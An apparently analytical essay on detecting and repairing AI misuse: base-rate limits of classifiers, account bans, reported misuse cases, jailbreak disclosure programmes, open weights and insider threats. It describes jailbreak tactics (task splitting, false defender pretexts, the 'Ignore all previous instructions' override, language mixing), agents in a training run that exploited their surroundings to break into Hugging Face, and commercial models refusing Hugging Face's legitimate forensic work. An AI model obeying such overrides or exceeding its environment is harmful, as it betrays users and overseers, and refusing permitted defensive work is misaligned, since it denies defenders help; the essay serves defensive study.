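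More sensitive alarms would catch some intruders sooner but would also produce more false positives. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a detection system. Attacks are so rare among ordinary events that even a small error rate on those events produces false alarms that far outnumber real detections.

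Suppose that people have 10 million conversations a day with an AI model, and that ten of them are seriously harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It sounds excellent, but each day it raises 9.5 true alarms on average and about 10,000 false ones. In general, if h is the harmful share of conversations, d the share of those that the classifier detects, and f the false-positive rate, the probability that an alarm is true is

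h × d / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

With these numbers, only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If an analyst needed five minutes per alarm, the developer would need about 104 analysts working eight-hour shifts to find the nine or ten real cases a day. A classifier that caught every harmful conversation would add only half a true alarm a day. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly one in a million. In the later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson acknowledged that the necessary rate might sometimes be unattainable.

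A second classifier of the same quality could examine only the flagged conversations. If its errors are independent of the first's, it would keep nine of the true alarms and ten of the false ones, few enough for one analyst to read in a morning.

Real checks are not independent, because they read the same words and often learn from similar examples. A security engineer who pastes in captured attack code to find out what it did will probably set off both classifiers. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 false alarms are of this kind, and that the second classifier flags half of them. More than a thousand false alarms then remain:

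| Checks | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| One classifier that misses nothing | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two independent classifiers | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Two classifiers confused by the same 2,000 conversations | 9 | 1,008 | 0.9% |

Misusers also try to lower the 95% detection rate. A developer measures that rate on known examples of misuse, but a real misuser rewords a request until it looks harmless. The second classifier reads only what the first one flags, so it cannot catch what the first one misses. Even if both classifiers read every conversation, a good disguise may fool them both.

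A more promising second check uses different evidence, such as how the customer pays, where the traffic comes from, or what else the account has done. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes related policies for computer networks. They include a waiting time before the response, because acting on every signal is too costly and ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

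### From a flagged message to a ban

An AI developer's input and output classifiers can block a message without an analyst's review. A false positive then interrupts a customer's conversation. A developer may accept 10,000 such interruptions among 10 million conversations a day, but it could hardly close 10,000 innocent customers' accounts a day. Developers can therefore let a classifier block messages on fairly weak evidence and require much stronger evidence before they ban anyone.

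Some of that evidence comes from reviewing whole accounts. Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of innocent conversations and only 10% of a misuser's, because the misuser disguises the requests well. The developer investigates any account with at least three flags in 50 conversations. If the flags are independent, an innocent account has about a one in 53,000 chance of being investigated, while the misuser's account has an 89% chance. Adding up flags across an account can therefore make a weak classifier useful. The independence assumption fails again for security engineers, whose everyday work may set off the classifier repeatedly, and a misuser can avoid the review by spreading the work over 50 accounts.

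People investigate the suspicious accounts that remain. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, having found them through automated safeguards and staff investigations. After a ban, its investigators use what they learned to improve the classifiers, and where appropriate they tell the authorities, the victims or other AI companies.

The best-known case is an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group, described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It built software that directed many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and broke each intrusion into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a server or testing a password. The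 operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were doing defensive tests. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people approved the important steps, such as starting an attack or choosing what to steal.

Anthropic says the group's sustained activity, which peaked at several requests a second, eventually led to its detection in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and warned affected organisations. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

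It is unclear how much the detection prevented. Most of the targets seem to have avoided a breach, but some of the attacks may have failed for other reasons, since Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot compare its detection time with Mandiant's median. The bans also did not remove anyone from the victims' networks, and there was evidence that the group had already handed its access to other teams, who could carry on without Claude.

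In a case from May 2026, according to Anthropic, a classifier blocked a request for Claude to write a grant application for research on altering the chikungunya virus, which could have made the virus more dangerous. A military institute was to do the research, so investigators looked further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform sent a competitor's model the sensitive requests that Claude would refuse.

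Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays that disguised the users' location, and told other AI companies and the authorities. The operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. Claude wrote much of the code that steered biology requests to more permissive models, because the operator had described the task as a fix for excessive refusals.

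Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and similar work could lead to vaccines, so the case is better evidence of evasion than of weapons development. It also shows that a ban is weak containment. After an intrusion, a bank can replace every employee's password and check who receives a new one, but an AI company cannot easily recognise a banned customer who returns, because it wants millions of people to be able to sign up within minutes.

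OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that returned after earlier action against it. The operation was using ChatGPT to write prompts for making videos, apparently with other models.

### What the provider can see

A company that runs a model on its own servers handles every request to it. Few network defenders have as complete a view of activity on their networks. Mandiant found that intruders hide in devices at the edge of a network and in the software that runs virtual machines, where standard monitoring tools often do not work.

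An AI company can also see harm while it is still being prepared. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all of them, partly because the group hid its aims and split the work across sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. Governments and United Nations experts, by contrast, have usually had to reconstruct weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources.

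Providers see only part of how their models are used. Some customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations, and the covert biology platform used one of these services. Several people may also share one account. Anthropic found a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist used only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software call the model, and the requests blended in with those of the keys' legitimate owners.

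Misusers can also spread a project across several companies' AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that they seldom stay on one platform and may use different models at different stages. Each company then sees only a fragment, which may look innocent. Companies can share intelligence to connect the fragments, but someone must first recognise one of them as part of a misuse attempt.

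Outsiders sometimes alert an AI company to misuse. After a tip from an investigative project called All Eyes on Wagner, Anthropic discovered that a Russian-speaking user was producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The investigators knew about the station, and Anthropic could see who was writing its scripts. The case resembles the 34% of Mandiant's investigations in which an outsider alerted the victim. Anthropic chose its published cases because they were notable, so they do not show what share of misuse it finds by itself or how much it misses.

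The Hugging Face intrusion shows that a company can have the relevant records and still not understand them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, OpenAI's agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed. OpenAI's security team noticed the strange activity during the later test. But Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) says that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the break-in only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

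### Reading intent

Most people who misuse AI are authorised customers, so an AI company's analyst has to judge what a customer means to do with an answer, and even a complete record may not show this. By contrast, a bank's analyst mainly has to establish whether a login is the employee's.

In April 2026 a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The studio had told these people that everyone on the service was human. Its instructions to Claude looked like those for the role-play and companion apps that many honest companies run, and no single conversation showed the deception or the charges for messages. Someone who compared the conversations with the studio's advertisements could have found the fraud.

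Biology has the same problem with higher stakes. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study and redesign toxins, work that could produce painkillers or poisons. Anthropic built its classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, so it let through most of these experts' work on new compounds, as intended. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in such areas, because classifiers cannot reliably identify a user's intent. It wants to reserve the most advanced biological abilities for users it has verified.

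Openly malicious requests are easier to judge, but a determined misuser soon stops making them. One Iranian group used 16 free accounts to build spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but did worse when the group split the work into smaller pieces that looked like ordinary web development.

Safeguards can also block defenders. After its July intrusion, Hugging Face wanted to use language models to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands. The security newsletter tl;dr sec identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished the job in hours. It says this work would usually take days.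 Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

The refusals do not seem to have harmed Hugging Face much, since it had already detected the break-in and had the equipment and expertise to run a large model itself. A hospital or a small retailer might have neither. Hugging Face advised other organisations to choose and check a model of their own before they need it, but it did not argue for removing the safeguards. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users.

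Milner and Weinberger argue in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don't have* that attack and defence often differ in who gives a command, on whose system and with what authority, rather than in the command itself. They work for Echo, which has a stake in defensive software, but their point is sound. They concede that a provider cannot simply believe customers who say they are authorised. The Chinese espionage group told Claude that it was doing defensive security work, and Hugging Face's staff could have said the same truthfully. To tell them apart, a provider would have had to check who they were and whose systems they were working on.

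## How flaws are reported and repaired

Red teams and monitoring staff find only some of a system's flaws. Customers, academics, hobbyists and rival companies find others, and they need a safe way to report them to someone who can make repairs. The software industry took decades to agree on a way to do this. AI companies have copied parts of it, but jailbreak reports are harder to act on than software vulnerability reports, because it is often unclear what would fully repair the flaw.

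### Coordinated disclosure

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it before anyone makes it public. The NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* recommends a dedicated email address or web form so that reports reach the right team. The report describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and the vendor (the software's maker) checks that the report is correct. Under NCC Group's *Global Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the security firm's researchers draft a technical advisory before they contact the vendor, then help the vendor understand how serious the flaw is.

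An authorised body can assign the flaw a CVE identifier, a serial number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, so that warnings and scanning tools refer to the same flaw in the same way for vendors and customers. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, another shared standard, rates severity from 0 to 10. The finder and the vendor agree on a deadline, traditionally a few months away. The vendor writes a patch, and both sides publish the details so that customers know what to install and why. If a flaw affects several vendors, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can act as go-between, as it has since 1988.

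The deadline is a compromise. Vendors wanted to keep flaws secret for as long as they liked, and some threatened finders with legal action. Some finders published everything at once to force a repair, which also showed attackers how to exploit the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, call the compromise hard-won. It can still break down. They cite an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, which they attribute to vendors making legal threats or breaking promises.

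Finders also need legal protection, because testing someone else's system without permission can be a crime. Many companies offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules. Good faith is harder to define in law. The CyberUp Campaign's *The question of defining good faith security research* collected views on this in Britain, and one criterion that emerged was an intention to improve security. A company watching an attack on its servers cannot examine the attacker's intention, though a court can do so later.

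Bounties pay people for valid reports, which gives them less reason to sell a flaw to criminals. *Security Mindset* recommends starting with small rewards, which bring in the flaws that are easy to find, and raising them later. An unclaimed large reward is some evidence that the flaw is rare.

AI has strained this system. In July 2026, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed the reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

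Valid reports can also pile up. Anthropic (2026) uses its models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, and people review the findings before the company discloses them. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew that 629 of the vulnerabilities, about 12%, had been patched. The share patched may be higher, since some reports were recent and a project may patch a flaw without telling Anthropic. But volunteers maintain much of this software, and reporting a flaw to them privately does not increase the time they have to fix it.

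### A reporting system for AI

*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by 34 authors from universities, companies and non-profit groups, proposed a similar system for general-purpose AI. Longpre and Appel summarise its three proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The proposals cover the form of the reports, the protection of the people who make them, and the route the reports take.

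Anyone who finds a flaw would fill in a standard report with the system's name, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. For harmful outputs, they should also say how often the outputs appear. This matters more for AI than for ordinary software because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a screenshot of one bad answer does not show whether the jailbreak works on 90 attempts in 100 or on one.

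Developers would run reporting programmes that cover safety problems as well as conventional security flaws. They would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Their terms of service often prohibit activities such as "reverse engineering", and a strict reading could deter honest testing.

A shared Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone affected, including rival developers and companies that build products on the model. A jailbreak for one model often works on others, so telling only one developer leaves the rest exposed. The center would also decide how long to keep a sensitive flaw secret.

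In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later compared 12 existing reporting systems. Eight coordinated with other organisations, nine allowed public disclosure and only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Developers complained that reports often named a model but not its version or how the finder had accessed it. "Claude" could mean a website, an API used by programmers or a feature inside another company's code editor, and each might need a different repair.

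The same researchers built FLARE-AI, a free tool that asks six required questions and prepares one report for many recipients. It was still a demonstration when they launched it in July 2026, and *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says it delivered reports to only a few organisations. One recipient is CERT/CC, whose experts can arrange disclosure and issue CVE identifiers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. The shared center therefore exists in a basic form, but nobody can make developers act on its reports.

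### Where a jailbreak finder can go

Barton-Cooper and Gleave concluded in August 2026 that people who find jailbreaks still lack a safe and reliable way to report them. Both have found serious jailbreaks. Gleave also runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and might gain from a better-funded system, but their complaints are specific enough to check.

They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For chemical and biological jailbreaks, each company required the finder to join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, if they had them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated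 reply. He had no way of knowing whether the company had quietly fixed the problem.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability explains some of this silence, since a written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They have no direct evidence that a company ignored a report for this reason. Google instead says that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines.

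The most serious complaint is about nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). Anthropic's NDA forbids participants from revealing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after they have been resolved. If the same jailbreak works on a competitor's model, it is unclear whether the finder may warn the competitor. The older custom in software was a temporary embargo on public disclosure, during which the finder could still tell other affected parties privately.

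The case for lasting secrecy is stronger for jailbreaks than for software flaws. A published software flaw is harmless to customers who have installed the patch, but a slightly altered version of a "fixed" jailbreak may still work, on the same model or on another company's. To allow for this, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix, and tell governments and other affected developers. This seems sensible, because neither a competitor's safety team nor a government office is likely to misuse the details.

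They also object that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules, even though a low grade makes their product look better. They want published criteria and a way to appeal to an independent expert. In the longer term, they want a clearinghouse like CERT/CC to receive the reports, grade them, alert every affected developer and publish statistics on how long repairs take.

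The draft severity scale that Anthropic published in summer 2026 is a start on common criteria, though only for hacking. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and reviewers may raise the calculated score but not lower it. The scale measures what a jailbreak adds to existing tools. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover it that month would have been serious, but one that makes a model find it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it. This is sensible, but it means a grade can go out of date even if neither the model nor the jailbreak has changed.

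### What the bounties pay for

Britain's NCSC and AISI have also considered how far the practice of disclosing software flaws can be adapted to AI safeguards. They distinguish bounty programmes from disclosure programmes and draw partly on AISI's experience of judging a public red-teaming contest, as Professional Security reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they advise developers to define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They warn that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that having a programme does not alone make a model safer. They left open how developers should repair weaknesses and judge their severity, and how public the programmes should be.

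The main jailbreak programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic differ most in their secrecy:

| Programme | Scope | Top reward | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | $35,000 | Approved applicants, NDA |
| Anthropic, cyber | Hacking jailbreaks, initially for Fable 5 | None | Open to anyone, no NDA, agreed timing for publication |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | $50,000 | Approved applicants, NDA |

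Rewards for reporting flaws have risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in an early programme that it described as a test of unreleased safeguards, and up to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives the current figure. OpenAI (2026) doubled its biology reward in July, but *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company's bug bounty now pays up to that amount for exceptional critical findings.

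OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bounty in March that covers misuse. It accepts reports of ways to evade account bans and of planted text that hijacks a customer's AI agent at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI leaves to its private programmes.

The best-documented result comes from a public challenge that Anthropic held in February 2025. Participants tried to make a model protected by classifiers answer eight levels of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports more than 300,000 exchanges from 339 participants in eight days. Four teams shared $55,000, and their methods included universal jailbreaks. An earlier version of the classifiers had withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts by 405 invited testers.

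The open contest may have succeeded because it attracted people Anthropic would not have thought to invite. But the classifiers changed between the two tests, so the comparison is only suggestive. More recently, over 1,000 hours of bounty testing on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak, according to Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026).

### A filter for every attack

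Paying for a report is useful only if it leads to a lasting repair. *Security Mindset* describes an organisation whose website its author tested every year, each time reporting the same cross-site scripting vulnerability in the same web form. Such a flaw lets an attacker submit program code through a form, and other visitors' browsers later run it. The correct repair is to encode whatever the site displays, so that browsers treat it as text. The client's developers instead wrote a filter to catch the particular attack text in the latest report. Their filters became more complicated every year, but the author got past them each time with a new text.

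The author thinks such lists have some value. The software industry needed to see many filters fail before it understood that it should concentrate on what a site displays, and one more example might have been what made this clear.

AI developers do not yet have a repair as definite as encoding. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that flaws in a model are harder to pin down because data shapes its behaviour. The AI testing organisation Transluce takes account of this in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which follows the customs of security disclosure only for severe, widely agreed weaknesses that have a feasible technical fix. The policy puts universal jailbreaks in this group and most other problems with a model's behaviour in a separate one.

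In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) argue that AI developers often repeat the filtering client's mistake. In safety fine-tuning, or refusal training, developers train the model against a known attack, and attackers then find another. A new defence needs data, training and tests, even though the attack may need only a new sentence. The paper reports that for 22 months, until July 2024, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override the instructions that app makers gave OpenAI's models.

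In one of the paper's demonstrations, GPT-4o refused to list tools for breaking into a car when asked in English or in Japanese, but it answered when the Japanese question asked for a reply in English. The paper suggests that the training examples covered each language but not a mixture of the two. The answer, which included a hammer and a crowbar, would be of little use to a thief, but the gap in the training could matter for a more dangerous question.

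The paper compares this with memory errors, the kind of flaw that Ross Anderson hoped a compiler might remove. In languages such as C, a program can run an attacker's data as if it were the program's own instructions. Engineers spent decades adding defences to C programs, and attackers got round them. Newer languages such as Rust largely prevent these errors by refusing to compile unsafe code unless the programmer marks it as an exception. A language model has a similar weakness because it reads the developer's instructions and the user's text as one stream.

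Williams-King and colleagues therefore want developers to build in security from the start. They recommend keeping trusted instructions strictly separate from user text. For very dangerous systems, they favour mathematical guarantees, such as either a proof that a simple program can check, showing that a proposed action is harmless, or a calculated upper limit on the probability of harm.

Separating instructions from other text would help most when an attacker plants a message to hijack someone else's AI agent. It would help less against misuse by customers, because a customer who asks for a scam letter is entitled to give the AI instructions. A proof would need a formal definition of harm, and the paper acknowledges that human intentions are hard to formalise.

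High assurance is also expensive. The paper cites a 400,000-line NASA program that cost about $30 million a year to maintain at 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, or about four bugs in total. At the rate the paper gives for ordinary professional software, a program that size would contain 6,000 to 20,000 bugs.

The paper predicts that attackers will keep winning until developers adopt more principled defences. That looks too pessimistic so far. AISI's experts later needed hours instead of minutes to break the best biological safeguards. Anthropic credits classifiers with making jailbreaks harder, and these are added to a finished model, which is the kind of defence the paper criticises.

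### One jailbreak or a whole class

A classifier is also a filter, but it can learn from examples and may recognise attacks that nobody has reported. Anthropic described a test of this in a 2025 report on its safeguards. It split about 16,000 prompts from a previous red-teaming exercise by date into an earlier and a later half. A language model wrote variations on the jailbreaks in the earlier half, and Anthropic trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

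This is good evidence that a repair can cover more than the example in the report. The website filters would have failed such a test, since each new attack text got past them. But the later prompts came from the same exercise, so many probably used similar methods, and they were written before the new classifier existed. An attacker who can probe the repaired system has a better chance of getting past it. Anthropic expects some future attacks to bypass such measures entirely.

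The repair also made the classifier stricter. On some sets of legitimate questions, including graduate-level biology, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could reduce these false positives by adding harmless advanced biology to the training data.

The main public evidence from 2026 is the success rate of over 99% that Anthropic reported for Fable 5's new classifier, which applies only to the Amazon researchers' technique, not to new ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic, and reply to Google that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The 2025 test supports this claim for related attacks, but it does not show that such a repair will last against people who are trying to defeat it.

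Developers can repair a classifier quickly. Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create one and another hour or two to evaluate it, although deploying it could take days. The company expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available at most one day in every five to ten. Even one day in ten is about 36 days a year, equivalent to 18 jailbreaks that each work for two days.

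How much repairing a flaw helps depends on the kind of misuse. Anthropic assumed that someone building a biological or chemical weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so repeated repairs could keep interrupting the work. A scammer could get a month's supply of fraudulent letters in an afternoon, before the flaw is repaired.

### Models that nobody can recall

When a model is hosted on its developer's servers, the developer can repair it for all users at once, without the patching delays of ordinary software. Hosting also helps the developer learn what to repair. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this policy hurts it with customers.

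The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version after release, but it cannot change or withdraw the copies people have already downloaded, and those will keep working. A bank that is slow to patch its software still wants the patch, but someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has a reason to keep the old copy.

One possible remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns the harmful skill. This is the nearest equivalent to using a safer programming language. In October 2026 AISI reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open-weight models that work with proteins. However, it might not survive fine-tuning, because a user could then supply the missing material.

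Open-weight models are also quite close to the best hosted ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, on 285 hacking challenges. It placed the model about eight months behind the leading closed models, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure. If this gap is typical, safeguards on a hosted model keep a new hacking ability from misusers for only about eight months. The delay still helps if defenders use it to find and patch the flaws that the next open-weight model will be able to exploit.

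The case for open weights rests partly on their usefulness to defenders. Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing, red-teaming, bug bounty work and exploit writing until it can better identify trustworthy users, though it accepts that security professionals do these things daily. An open-weight model can help with them without a check on who the user is, and it keeps sensitive data in-house, as GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face after the company's July break-in.

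Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, which is an advantage for honest users. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 would not have affected a hospital that relied on a local model for its defences. Independent researchers can also study an open-weight model's parameters and test repairs without the developer's permission.

Hosted providers can meet some of these needs by giving vetted defenders looser safeguards, as OpenAI does through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. But a small firm already under attack may not have time to apply.

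The argument for open weights is strongest when misusers can already get equivalent help elsewhere, as with scam letters and routine hacking. It is weakest for biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic and the developer could not recall the model once released. A developer that plans to release a model's weights should therefore test the model as a misuser would run it, without classifiers and after further training has removed its refusals.

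## What happens to defence when staff lose commitment

Organisational commitment is a worker's attachment to an employer and willingness to act in its interest. Security depends on it more than most work does, because much of the job is tedious and neglect goes unnoticed at first. For example, if an analyst stops caring and closes alerts without reading them, the manager sees only that the queue is getting shorter.

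Lost commitment can weaken a defence in four ways. An angry employee may steal data or sabotage a system. Many more may become careless, skipping tiresome rules or delaying patches. Some may notice a flaw, or a colleague behaving oddly, and say nothing. Skilled defenders may leave, taking unwritten knowledge with them. All four also happen for other reasons, since loyal people make mistakes and good engineers move for better pay. Hardly any of the research shows that lost commitment came before a failure and that the defence would otherwise have held, and a researcher would need to show both to blame the failure on lost commitment.

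### How many breaches involve insiders

In Verizon's annual breach study, the *2026 DBIR* (2026), outsiders were behind 88% of breaches and insiders were involved in 12%, down from 18% a year earlier. Most of these insiders had made a mistake, such as sending a file to the wrong person. Deliberate abuse of access accounted for 766 breaches, or 3.4% of the total, compared with 8% and then 7% in the previous two editions.

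Even deliberate abuse is usually not hostile. Verizon gives convenience as the motive in 60% of these cases, such as emailing company files to a personal account to work from home. Money was a motive in 33%, espionage in 4% and a grudge in 4%. If those proportions hold for all 766 breaches, insiders with those last three motives caused at most about 1.4% of breaches overall, and those with a grudge caused fewer than one in 700.

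The true figures could be higher, because insiders use access their employer gave them, which makes their thefts hard to spot. Verizon could identify the culprit's type of job in only 89 cases. It attributes part of the recent decline to changes in which organisations contribute data and how well they detect insiders. Counting breaches also gives a clerk's theft of a customer list the same weight as an administrator's theft of everything.

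Carelessness is far more common. People contributed unintentionally to 62% of breaches, but this share includes employees deceived by outsiders, so it doesn't measure disaffection. A bookkeeper who rushes to pay a fake invoice for someone posing as the boss may be too eager to help. Similarly, 67% of employees who use AI services on work devices do so through non-corporate accounts, and source code is the data they submit most often. Many of them are probably trying to work faster.

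### A model of growing grievance

*The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, examines how satisfied employees turn hostile. It begins with three incidents in which disgruntled insiders did deliberate harm, and uses public records to rate each insider from −2 to +2 on engagement with the job, connection to colleagues and *perceived organisational support*, the belief that the organisation values one's work and cares about one's wellbeing. Perceived support was negative in all three cases, engagement in two and connection in one. Apparently a person can enjoy the work, get on with the team and still betray the employer. But the raters knew the outcome of each case, and they had no comparison group of unhappy employees who did no harm.

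The researchers then surveyed insider-threat specialists, one from each organisation, and received 23 usable responses. The specialists estimated how supported and how fairly treated their colleagues felt, and how often employees committed theft or sabotage by computer. An extra point of support on a five-point scale was associated with 1.04 points less misbehaviour (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 2.71), and an extra point of fair treatment with 0.35 points less (0.12 to 0.78).

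These intervals exclude zero but are wide, and the survey has more serious problems than its small size. Only 22% of respondents answered every question, so the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. The same person judged both support and misbehaviour, so a specialist who dislikes the employer may rate it poorly on both. Misbehaviour could also reduce support, for example if a theft leads managers to treat everyone with suspicion. Moore and colleagues accept that their result may not apply to other organisations and does not establish cause.

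Their simulation shows how a grievance might grow in an organisation of about 1,000 people. Each month 10% of satisfied employees become dissatisfied, and 10% of the dissatisfied recover, apart from a core who never do. Some of the dissatisfied become disgruntled, meaning that they are more or less out to harm the employer. They may then recover, resign or attack, and 0.2% of them attack in any year. With about 150 disgruntled employees at a time, the expected number of incidents over 20 years is

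150 × 0.002 × 20 = 6

If employees become dissatisfied half as fast and recover one and a half times as fast, the total falls to about three.

That halving follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has observed it. The researchers chose most of the monthly rates to reproduce overall satisfaction levels from large surveys, and they acknowledge that the result is very sensitive to the attack rate. The model is more useful as a reminder of how rare attackers are, even among disgruntled employees. If 0.2% of disgruntled employees attack each year, 499 out of 500 do not, so an employer who treats them all as suspects will be wrong about almost all of them.

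### Measuring commitment by questionnaire

A larger survey asked employees about themselves. Safa and Abroshan (2025), in *The Effect of Organizational Factors on the Mitigation of Information Security Insider Threats*, analysed 482 questionnaires from staff at several British companies. They separated affective commitment (emotional attachment to the employer), normative commitment (a sense of duty to stay) and continuance commitment (the cost of leaving). They then estimated how strongly each of these, along with other factors, was related to an employee's attitude towards protecting information:

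| Factor | Reported effect on attitude | Simple correlation with attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 0.722 | 0.198 |
| Security training | 0.716 | 0.375 |
| Normative commitment | 0.698 | 0.295 |
| Personal norms | 0.662 | 0.402 |
| Job security | 0.658 | 0.430 |
| Affective commitment | 0.604 | 0.267 |
| Continuance commitment | 0.403 | 0.203 |
| Organisational support | 0.302 | 0.396 |

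The reported effects are too large to be standardised coefficients, as the paper calls them. A standardised coefficient gives the change in attitude, in standard deviations, when one factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The squares of the reported coefficients add up to about 3. When the factors are positively correlated with one another, as these are, that sum cannot exceed 1, because together the factors cannot explain more than all of the variation.

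The simple correlations are at least possible, and they are much weaker. Affective commitment correlates with attitude at 0.267, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. The factors also rank in a different order. Organisational support has the smallest reported effect, which Safa and Abroshan conclude is not significant, but its simple correlation is higher than those of job satisfaction and all three kinds of commitment. The paper's text at one point lists job satisfaction among the rejected hypotheses, but its results table marks it as supported.

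The study's main problem is that it measures security behaviour by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I do not abuse my legitimate access to systems." Someone who does abuse their access is unlikely to admit it. The researchers also did not follow anyone over time to see whether those who lost commitment later broke the rules. In *SoK*, a systematic review of the psychology of insider threats, Saddiqa and Ruohonen found this side of the field underdeveloped and in need of stronger theory. Commitment plausibly improves everyday conduct a little, but its effect on serious attacks is unknown.

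### Colleagues who knew and said nothing

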